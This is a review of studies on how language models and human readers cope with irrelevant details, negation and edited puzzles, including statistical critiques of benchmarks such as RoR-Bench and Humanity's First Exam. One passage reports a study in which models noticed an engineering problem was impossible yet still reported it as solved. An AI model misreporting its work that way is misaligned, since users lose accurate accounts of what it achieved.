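Akimitsu estimated the overall effect with a regression that treats each response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) as the sum of how accurate the model usually is, how easy the problem usually is, a fixed amount for the red herring, a fixed amount for the request to explain, and chance. The red herring lowered accuracy by an estimated 12.3 percentage points. This is almost exactly the average of the two differences in the table, because every model got every version equally often.

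The regression is more useful for estimating how uncertain the result is. Responses to the same problem tend to be wrong together, so 45,402 responses provide much less evidence than 45,402 independent tests would. Given that there were only 60 problems, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 18 points.

Adding the red herring lowered accuracy for 37 of the 38 models. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, and the worst-affected model lost 27.3. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't noticeably reduce the loss caused by the red herring. The explanations show that most of the extra errors came from the reasoning. The share of explanations that matched the worked solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the share in which the answer followed from the reasoning barely changed.

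Models that reason by default lost about as many points as the others:

| Type of model | Number | No red herring | Red herring | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | −11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | −12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | −13.9 |

Akimitsu shows that reasoning models are still vulnerable to irrelevant content, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger conclusion that reasoning gives no protection. The models that reason by default lost about 17% of their right answers, while those with no reasoning mode lost about 31%. Even in percentage points, the data are compatible with the models without a reasoning mode losing 8 points more. The two groups also contain different models from different companies, so a better test would be to run the same model with reasoning switched on and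 off, but Akimitsu left every model on its default settings.

The title's claim about confidence has even less support. Akimitsu asked models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10, and they rated the versions with red herrings 0.18 points easier on average. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and a difficulty rating doesn't directly measure confidence in an answer.

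### Who checked the passages

The most serious problem with the economics study is that the paper describes no independent check that the passages were irrelevant. Akimitsu, its only author, has withheld the problems to keep them out of training data, so readers can't judge the passages from the paper alone. Other researchers can request the problems if they agree not to republish them or train models on them.

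It can be hard to make sure that a detail added to an economics problem is irrelevant. Suppose that a problem describes a firm's costs and adds that it spent $2 million on advertising last year. The advertising doesn't matter if the question asks how much the firm should produce, because the money is already spent, but it does matter if the question asks for the firm's total profit since it opened. A badly worded question could be read either way.

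A minority of faulty passages could account for the whole result. If 15 of the 60 passages changed the problem, and accuracy fell by 50 points on those and not at all on the others, the average loss would be 12.5 points. Looking for problems where nearly all the strong models switch to the same new answer might reveal such passages. The study also didn't test people, so it's unclear whether the same passages would mislead economists.

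The grading seems sound by comparison. Two AI judges, neither of them among the 38 models, agreed on 97.6% of the answers they both marked. The red herring had a larger effect, 21 points, on answers that a simple rule could mark without an AI judge.

### Prompts full of unrelated material

People often give models long prompts that contain search results, documents or earlier conversations, much of it useless for the task. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested how such material affects models with NoisyBench, which combines 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests. They gave seven reasoning models each question on its own and with three kinds of distractor: random documents, random chat histories, and misleading text that resembles the question. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

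| Task | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Logic (BBEH-Mini) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| Combining facts from documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Customer service for a shop (TauBench) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

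Performance fell in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely and depended partly on the model. With misleading text, DeepSeek R1's score on the competition maths fell from 76.0 to 41.4, while the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 93.0 to 90.0.

The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 80%. It comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with misleading text. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores is

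$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

This average depends heavily on the lowest scores. For example, the harmonic mean of 90 and 10 is 18, while their ordinary mean is 50. The small model's score on one customer service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which greatly lowered its average. With the ordinary mean, the drops would still be large, at about 45% instead of 80.6% for the small model and about 29% instead of 38.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

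Some of the misleading text may not have been irrelevant, though. For the reasoning tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the text and checked it, and the checks removed only 2.7% of the questions. In the GSM-NoOp replication, GPT-5.5 rejected nearly 88% of the clauses. The two models applied different standards, but the contrast suggests that Gemini's check was lenient. For the science questions, Lee and colleagues describe the added text as "conflicting". A model may understand a question and still take account of a document that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give.

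This objection applies much less to the random documents. Lee and colleagues sampled 100 documents for each question from an unrelated collection and checked that none contained the question or relevant information. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost about 6 points on the competition maths and 12 on the science questions.

### Similarity and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues also measured how similar each distractor was in content to its question, and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. In the groups with more similar distractors, accuracy was lower and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer responses, so the added text alone doesn't explain the extra reasoning.

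This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, who found that on-topic sentences hurt performance more than off-topic ones. But the five groups mix all three kinds of distractor. The most similar distractors are probably mostly text that Gemini wrote to be misleading, so the effect could come from how that text was written as well as from its similarity to the question.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning can make performance worse when there are distractors. They suggest that a model treats relevant-looking text as useful and bases later reasoning on it. This is plausible, but their evidence is a correlation, and a confusing question could cause both longer reasoning and more errors. To tell whether longer reasoning causes the errors, researchers would need to vary how long a model reasons about the same question.

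The economics study gives some evidence that longer reasoning doesn't always lead to more mistakes. Asking for an explanation made responses longer and more accurate, with or without a red herring. Models that reason by default used about the same number of reasoning tokens with and without a red herring, so the extra mistakes they made with one didn't come from longer reasoning.

Training gave mixed results. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a separate set of questions with distractors. With misleading text, the model averaged 24.6 before training, 16.7 after fine-tuning on example answers, and 31.5 after training that rewarded right answers. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information in the prompt raised the average to 33.4. Training on worked solutions had been very effective in GSM-DC, but the test problems there closely resembled the training problems.

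### Why the school maths result looks so different

Part of the difference may come from how hard the tasks are. *EXCISE* (2026), a study of distracting sentences in medical exam questions, found that they changed a model's answer most often when the right option and the wrong one favoured by the sentence were already nearly tied. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that "not" was less likely to change an answer the model had been confident about. That confidence led to errors in the negation test, where the answer should have changed, but it helps with distractors, where the answer should stay the same.

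The results of the economics study and the replication may be closer than they look. In the economics study, accuracy fell from 58.7% to about 46.4%, so the odds of a right answer fell by roughly 40%, from 1.42 to 0.86. If a distractor reduced the odds by the same proportion for a model that gets 95% of school maths problems right, its accuracy would fall only to roughly 92%. On the 117 problems that passed the strict check in the replication, that would mean three or four extra mistakes, too few to detect reliably.

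In the economics study, however, red herrings didn't appear to do more damage as problems got harder. Scores fell by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest and by only 6.1 on the quarter they rated hardest. This is partly because the models never solved many of the hardest problems even without red herrings, so their scores on those couldn't fall. The ratings were also a poor guide to which problems a model would get right.

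For short distractors, length seems to matter less than content. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) reports that adding harmless filler without numbers to school maths problems lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A hundred random documents can lower accuracy more, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show. A longer passage is also more likely to contain details that seem relevant or actually are.

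Similarity is probably more important. The distractors in GSM-DC have the same form as the relevant sentences and often mention the same places and shops. *DAGGER* (2026), which tests models on maths problems in Bangla, argues that surface features aren't enough to filter out a distractor about people and events already in the problem. The clauses that passed the check in the replication were more varied, and some were easy to ignore.

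The choice of models explains some of the differences, since GSM-DC and the study with the sentence about cats used models from 2025 or earlier. But it can't explain the whole gap between the economics and school maths results, because both of those studies tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The school maths clauses that passed the check barely affected these two models, but both were among the 37 that did worse on the economics problems with red herrings.

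## Small edits that change the right answer

Some tests edit the text so that the right answer changes, whereas a distractor is meant to leave it the same. The edit often alters a single word or phrase, or puts the same words in a different order. Adding "not" is one example. The error to look for is undersensitivity, which means that the model keeps its old answer.

### Cue words and word order

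The early tests used models fine-tuned for a single task, and they mostly revealed shortcuts the models had picked up from the training examples. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a system reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would leave people without a real alternative.

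BERT's best run scored 77%, while people with no training in the task averaged 80%. But when Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. Nobody can do the task properly that way, so the statements had to contain clues to the right answer. One clue was the word "not". When only one statement contained it, that statement was the right choice 61% of the time, but only 52% of the time on the final test questions, so "not" can't account for the score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker clues in other common words, such as "is" and "do".

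Niven and Kao then added a copy of each question with the claim negated. If the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right choice is the statement that used to be wrong. A system that uses only the two statements makes the same choice both times, so it gets one of the two questions right and scores 50%. BERT was given the whole argument, but its best run scored only 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about how to understand arguments. That seems fair for this version of BERT, though it had only 1,210 training examples.

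McCoy and colleagues looked at a different shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). In their test, HANS, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first that contains all of its words. An invented example is "The baker thanked the customer" followed by "The customer thanked the baker". BERT and the other models tested nearly always predicted that the second sentence followed, so they did very well on the pairs where it did. On the pairs where it didn't, they scored below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

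Gardner and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of editing into a general method. They had experts make small changes to questions in ten existing tests, usually ones that changed the right answer, and called each group of related questions a contrast set. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original questions.

Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Out of Order*, tried a much cruder edit, shuffling all the words at random. On many standard tasks, models based on BERT kept 75% to 90% of their correct answers. Some of this is unsurprising, because words like "dull" and "predictable" reveal a film reviewer's opinion in any order, and a model that guessed between two answers would keep half of its correct ones by chance. But a model that ignores word order can't distinguish "the baker thanked the customer" from "the customer thanked the baker".

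Researchers usually test current chat models without first fine-tuning them on similar questions, so shortcuts of this sort matter less. But the models' training data includes many puzzles with their solutions, so they can also produce a right answer by recalling a solution rather than following the text.

### Altered versions of well-known puzzles

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested whether models still give the familiar answer to a puzzle after someone has changed it. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly from online brain-teasers and puzzle collections for children. They then changed a few words in each so that it needed a completely different solution. Changing only the numbers didn't count. At least one moderator checked every pair for mistakes and ambiguity. The test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of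 image questions.

In one pair, two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. In the original, they drive towards each other and meet after 300 ÷ 130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The table gives some results for text problems. For the last column, Yan and colleagues told the model that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that it should follow the literal wording.

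| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 27.9% |

Scores fell by an average of 52 points without the guarantee. Models that reasoned first did better on the original puzzles but no better on the altered ones. This is surprising because working through the car problem step by step should make the mistake easier to catch.

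Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution, and models did especially badly on these. DeepSeek R1 got 3% right and o1 got 14%. Without them, R1 would still have scored only about 28% on the altered problems and o1 about 34%, so the unsolvable problems aren't the main reason for the low scores.

Yan and colleagues report that o1 also got the car problem wrong in English. This is weaker evidence, because their translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which could also describe two cars driving towards each other. The Chinese wording has them driving back to back, which clearly means away from each other.

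Huang and colleagues (2025) found smaller drops on harder problems in *MATH-Perturb*. They edited 279 difficult competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about 13. Some of that loss may be because the edited problems were harder than the originals, which is less of a concern with the cars. The drops on RoR-Bench may be larger because famous puzzles appear many times in training text in nearly the same words, so models know their solutions better.

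### Misreading, memory or a presumed typing error

The table lists three mistakes that could lead a model to say the cars meet after 2.3 hours, with a way to check for each.

| Explanation | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model treats "away from" as "towards". | Ask the model to restate the problem, and see whether the cars now approach each other. |
| Memory | The familiar wording brings up the familiar solution, and the new condition has little effect. | Put the same condition in a puzzle that has no famous version, and see whether the error becomes rarer. |
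| Presumed typing error | The model registers the change but assumes that the writer made a mistake. | Tell the model that the wording is deliberate, and see whether the error goes away. |

Presuming a typing error can be sensible here, because people rarely ask when two cars driving apart will meet. The same is true of "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yan and colleagues added their guarantee to test whether this presumption explained the wrong answers. With it, o1 regained 11 of the 56 points it had lost on the altered problems, but DeepSeek R1 regained fewer than 4 of the 64 it had lost.

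These figures are only a rough guide to how many errors were charitable corrections. The guarantee may have recovered some points by making models attend more closely to the wording in general, which has nothing to do with typing errors. Models may also have kept correcting some questions despite the guarantee, since people who promise that their question is correct can still mistype it.

In a stricter test, Yan and colleagues showed the models the original puzzle and its solution as an example, then gave them the altered version with the guarantee. The change is hard to mistake for a typing error when both versions are visible, but o1 still got only 49% right and R1 got 29%. Seeing the old solution might also encourage a model to repeat it, as happened in some of the negation tests, but scores went up. The models' assumption that the change was a typing error therefore probably explains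 some of their mistakes, but not most.

Adding the guarantee to the prompt also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when a puzzle asked whether a game was fair, a model might question the definition of "fairness" and refuse to give a definite answer. Models that take every word literally will notice more edits, but they may be worse at answering ordinary questions.

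The best evidence for memory comes from the questions about images, many of which were famous optical illusions. One image shows identical shaded diamonds that seem to get darker from the top of the picture to the bottom. The original question asks whether the whole picture appears to get darker, and the altered question asks whether each diamond does. GPT-4.5 scored 91% on the original image questions and 18% on the altered ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63% and 38%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that GPT-4.5 and two other OpenAI models were much more likely to describe where the image came from. The memory explanation predicts this pattern, because recognising an illusion helps with the original question but makes it easier to miss that the question has changed. However, this evidence comes from comparing a few models that differ in many other ways.

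Careless misreading explains the results less well. If the errors were careless, a model should often get the problem right on another try. Yan and colleagues gave each model five tries, and scores still fell a lot when one right answer was enough. A model could misread a problem the same way every time, but the most obvious cause would then be the familiar version. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) compare this kind of error to weak inhibitory control in people, which is difficulty holding back a habitual response.

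Models may also assume that a question has an answer, even when the problem has no solution. GPT-4.5 recognised only 13% of these problems as unsolvable. When given the guarantee and one example of an unsolvable problem, it recognised 58%, so it could often detect that something was wrong. DeepSeek R1 improved much less, from 3% to 11%.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on engineering problems, each paired with an impossible version. It found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. A wrong final answer therefore doesn't prove that the model missed the edit, so researchers need to check its working as well.

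### How much newer models have improved

All the models in the RoR-Bench table date from early 2025 or before, and today's models are far more capable. SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 multiple-choice trick questions that need only a high-school education, gives some idea of the change. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. Its developers used to say that people outscored every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed out that claim on their website. The best models now seem to be about level with people on these questions, although nine people is a very small sample.

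SimpleBench doesn't compare original questions with edited ones, so it can't show whether newer models still answer the familiar version of an altered puzzle. Models may also have seen older altered puzzles, and discussions of them, in their training data, so repeating the RoR-Bench experiment today would require new edits. It would also help to include new puzzles that are as easy as the altered ones but don't resemble any famous puzzle. If models solved those but still failed on the altered classics, difficulty couldn't explain the failures.

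### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested current models on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

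The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. This looks like a big drop, but some drop is inevitable when one error in 16 answers means failure. If a model has the same probability *p* of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, the probability of getting *k* answers in a row right is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ right}) = p^k$$

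| Single-try accuracy | 4 right out of 4 | 16 right out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 44.0% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

A model with 97% accuracy should therefore pass only about 61% of families, much less than the 85.8% that the leading models averaged. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of prompts right on a single try. The formula predicts that it would pass 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%.

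The formula fails because errors aren't independent. Astra gets 2.2% of answers wrong, or about 0.35 per family of 16 answers. But all of these errors fall in the 7.6% of families that it fails, so failed families contain an average of 4.6 wrong answers each. We would expect roughly this average if, in most failed families, Astra got one of the four prompts wrong every time and the other three right every time. Other patterns could also produce it, but randomly scattered errors could not.

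Questions also differ in difficulty, which makes the formula too pessimistic even if each try is independent of the others. Suppose that a model always answers half the questions correctly and has an 80% chance on each of the rest. Its average accuracy is 90%, so the formula gives it a 65.6% chance of getting a question right four times. The true average is higher:

$$\frac{1^4 + 0.8^4}{2} = 0.705$$

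*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating variation between tasks from variation between repeated attempts at the same task.

In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about satellite images, each model answered 226 questions three times. The results show that a model's repeated answers can be far from independent. The table compares the number of questions each model got right or wrong all three times with the number expected if every answer had the same chance of being right.

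| Model | Single-try accuracy | Always right: expected | Always right: actual | Always wrong: expected | Always wrong: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 158 | 193 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 54 | 93 | 12 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 15 | 42 | 48 | 84 |

Opus got 20 questions wrong every time. If its errors had been independent, there would have been about one such question in every three runs of the whole test. Most of its mistakes were on questions it consistently got wrong. Luna was much less predictable, giving both right and wrong answers to 100 of the 226 questions.

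Models can also repeat the same wrong answer. In *Seeing the Invisible* (2026), which tests models on questions about images of radio signals, open models gave the same wrong answer on all four tries for 25.2% of questions, compared with 8.1% for closed models. About a third of the open models' errors came from a bias toward a particular answer letter, which has nothing to do with the question's meaning.

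If a model gets the original question right every time and the edited version wrong every time, the edit is very likely the cause. If its answers to both versions vary, a single wrong answer after the edit may be chance. Having the model always choose the most probable token reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used that method to run four models twice on the same 6,596 wordings of school maths problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results switched between right and wrong. The paper attributes this to small variations in how the software runs the models. Researchers who find that an edit changes 2% of a model's results therefore need to check how many would have changed without it.

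A single run can also make two models look more alike than they are. In the study of impossible engineering problems, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had first-run scores too close to separate statistically. Over repeated runs on one set of 25 solvable problems, Astra solved all 25 every time, while Sol solved 16 every time and failed each of the other 9 at least once.

### What the easy questions measure

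Error rates on Humanity's First Exam don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This suits a test meant to find weaknesses, but it excludes the many easy questions that all five models always got right. The newer models probably make errors less often on everyday questions than on the exam.

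Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with 96% to 98% for the five best models. That average doesn't show how many raters would have answered all 16 prompts in a family correctly. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would pass only about 21% of families, but people's errors probably cluster too.

Most of the failures had little to do with language. Kelly and colleagues classified 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, where 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. A model that miscounts objects may still have understood the question. Of the 544 prompts, 228 contained only text, and a separate family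 score for those would be much more useful for judging whether models follow small changes in a sentence's meaning.

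## How human readers do on the same kinds of test

Many of the studies above tested only models, so it's hard to tell which errors a careful person would also make. Psychologists have studied for decades how people read negation and why they overlook wrong words. More recently, several groups have given people and models the same questions. The results depend heavily on whether people could look back at the text and on what the researchers counted as a right answer.

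### How people read a negated sentence

Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's response to each word as someone reads. Part of this response is the N400, a negative shift in voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at about 400. The review *Neuropragmatics* links the size of the N400 to the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory and fitting it to the context. "Socks" produces a large N400 in "He spread the warm bread with socks". A false statement can have the same effect. Dutch trains are yellow, and *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes an experiment in which calling them white produced a larger N400 than calling them yellow.

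In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues used this response to study "not". Participants read simple sentences in parts and indicated whether each sentence was true.

| Sentence | True? | Are the nouns related? | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird. | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle. | No | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird. | No | Yes | Smaller |
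| A sparrow is not a vehicle. | Yes | No | Larger |

The size of the N400 followed the third column, not the second. At this early stage, the brain responded to whether the two nouns belonged together, and "not" made no difference.

Response times show a similar pattern. People usually take longer to judge negated sentences than ordinary ones, and among negated sentences they take longer over the true ones. To explain both findings, Fischler and colleagues proposed that people read a negated sentence in two steps. Given "A sparrow is not a vehicle", they first consider "A sparrow is a vehicle" and notice the mismatch, then apply the "not".

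In Ettinger's test, BERT prefers "bird" to "tree" after "A robin is not a", which resembles the early human response. But people then work out whether the sentence is true, while the test measures only BERT's predictions. The N400 therefore allows a model's word probabilities to be compared with a person's response in the first half-second after a word, but not with what the person concludes about the sentence.

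Psychologists often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also the training penalty described earlier. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) compared surprisal from language models with two brain responses, the N400 and the later P600, in three German experiments. Surprisal didn't consistently match either response, partly because simple associations between words affected the models' probabilities, particularly in smaller models.

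### When a negation has a purpose

People rarely have a reason to say that a sparrow isn't a vehicle. In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) suspected that this was why "not" seemed to have no early effect on readers. Gubelmann and Handschuh later raised the same objection to tests of masked language models.

They first asked 30 students to rate sentences for truth and for how natural they would sound in conversation, on scales from 1 to 5. They used the ratings of the true negated versions to choose 120 sets of sentences in which negation sounded natural and 120 in which it didn't. They then recorded brain responses from other students, who only had to read the sentences, and analysed the data from 24 of these students. The table gives the average ratings for each type of negated sentence and one example of each.

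| Example | Truth | Naturalness | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous. | 4.52 | 3.90 | Smaller |
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe. | 1.39 | 1.36 | Larger |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous. | 4.77 | 1.93 | Larger |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very safe. | 1.25 | 1.26 | Larger |

In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, just as they do without "not". The readers must have registered the negation within about 400 milliseconds. In the unnatural sentences, true and false words produced similar responses. Yet the students who rated sentences like the one about vests had no trouble recognising them as true. A large N400 therefore doesn't mean a reader has misunderstood a sentence.

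Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Informative Use of Negation*, people had to guess the meanings of invented words, so being told what a word did not mean was useful. The word "not" still had no effect on their N400, a brain response related to processing word meaning.

*To predict or not to predict* (Spychalska, Haase and Werning, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Participants compared sentences with pictures, and the researchers varied how many endings the context allowed. Whether or not the sentences were negated, false ones produced a larger N400 than true ones when one ending was easy to predict, and true ones produced the larger N400 when several endings were possible. This suggests that the size of the N400 depends on how predictable the next word is. That would fit the earlier results, since a reader who sees "A sparrow is not a" has almost no chance of guessing the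 next word.

Word associations could still have influenced some of these results. Farshchi (2026), in *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, reduced this problem by using opposites. After a passage about a patient deeply asleep following surgery, readers saw that the patient was either "not awake" or "not asleep". The false version, "not asleep", produced the larger N400, although "asleep" is closely associated with the passage. These are preliminary results from 15 people.

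Without context, people seem to read negation in two steps. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) had 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" and move a mouse to mark the meaning on a scale, for example from "bad" to "good". Between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, they moved the mouse towards the adjective's side of the scale, as though the "not" weren't there. From 700 milliseconds, they moved it towards the other side. They stopped short of where people placed the opposite adjective, so "not good" ended up less negative than "bad". A second group of 55 people showed the same pattern.

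In a separate experiment, Zuanazzi and colleagues measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and used them to identify which adjective a person had read. They could still do this when the adjective was negated, but less accurately. They concluded that negation weakens the brain's representation of an adjective but doesn't turn it into the representation of the opposite adjective.

This looks a little like the bakery example, where "not" narrowed the gap between "Yes" and "No" without reversing it. But a partial shift is often correct with adjectives, because a meal can be not good without being bad, whereas a bakery that is not open on Monday is closed.

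### Wrong words that people overlook

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The question is a small-edit test for people, because the one wrong word should change their answer but often doesn't.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives a similar example about Snoopy, the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*. When people are asked which comic strip features Snoopy, a black and white cat, many don't notice the mistake. They are more likely to notice if the question calls him a mouse, which is less similar to a dog. The usual explanation is that readers check a word's meaning only roughly against what they remember, so they can miss a wrong word that is close enough in meaning to the right one.

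In experiments of this kind, researchers tell people to say "wrong" if they detect an error, so politeness is a less likely explanation for missed errors. Someone who answers *Peanuts* in ordinary conversation may have noticed the slip and ignored it, but someone told to report slips has no reason to do that.

Early language models made similar mistakes. One question in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asks who designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid", although the church is in Barcelona. A version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer, which leaves the error uncorrected, to 72% of such questions.

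People can also accept a sentence that doesn't mean what they think it means. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but it compares a number of people with nothing. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" seems to mean that every head injury needs attention, but it literally means that you can ignore all of them. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) reports that these two illusions are very strong in people. A third illusion involves words such as "ever", which normally need a negation in the right place. In an invented example, "The shops that no customer liked will ever reopen" may pass as correct because it contains "no". This illusion appears only when people have to judge quickly or read one word at a time.

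### Soup on the table

Irrelevant sentences mislead people too, though adding one of Jia and Liang's distractors lowered human scores only slightly. A more recent comparison uses short descriptions of everyday events, many of which include a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about simple situations. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another version the soup is on the table, so turning on the stove shouldn't heat it. People and models both did well on the first version and badly on the second, although only one word had changed.

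People averaged 71% overall, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma 4-12B, a much smaller model, scored 61%, but its errors matched people's most closely. The table compares Gemma with people on eight of the 11 types of question. Gemma's figures are the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so a positive number means that the model gave the right answer a higher probability.

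| Type of question | People | Gemma 4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes something's state, such as wetting it | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action changes something's position | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves something's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| "In front" or "behind", with distant places | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves something's position unchanged | 70% | −1.0 |
| "In front" or "behind", with nearby objects | 67% | 1.3 |
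| Compass directions, with distant places | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, with nearby objects | 58% | −7.3 |

The two columns rank the questions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89 across all types of question. That figure probably somewhat overstates how closely models resemble people, because Studdiford and Lupyan highlighted the best match out of many models. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, but the most accurate ones resembled people less because they avoided many of the errors people made.

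In a second experiment with 70 people, the researchers repeated questions that participants had got wrong and asked them to justify their new answers. People often made the same mistake and defended it, so the errors weren't just careless slips. According to the paper, a wrong answer the first time made another wrong answer nearly four times as likely. It's unclear what this figure compares, because the description mentions repeating only the questions people got wrong.

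### Mistakes or reasonable guesses

Some of these mistakes may be reasonable guesses. If a story mentions soup and then says that Ali turns on the stove, a reader who expects every detail to matter will suppose that Ali is about to heat the soup. The question asks for the more likely ending, and the only options are "warmer" and "colder". A reader could likewise expect the detail about Oliver's small kiwis to matter.

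Changing the food also had a very large effect. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder. When it was stew, fewer than 1% did. Studdiford and Lupyan take this as evidence that people match the scene to familiar patterns rather than apply a general rule about heat. But people usually heat stew on a stove and drink coffee from a cup, so the food is also evidence about what Ali plans to do, and using it isn't clearly an error.

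People's mistakes on the compass questions are harder to excuse. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali, whatever Ali's plans are. People got questions like this right only 58% of the time for nearby objects and 64% of the time for distant places such as Chicago.

The wording clearly matters, but Studdiford and Lupyan's explanation doesn't fit all the results. They suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people don't normally think in compass directions, while a city brings to mind a map. If that were the whole explanation, people should do better with nearby objects when asked what is in front of or behind Ali. They did worse with nearby objects on those questions too, scoring 67%, compared with 75% for distant places.

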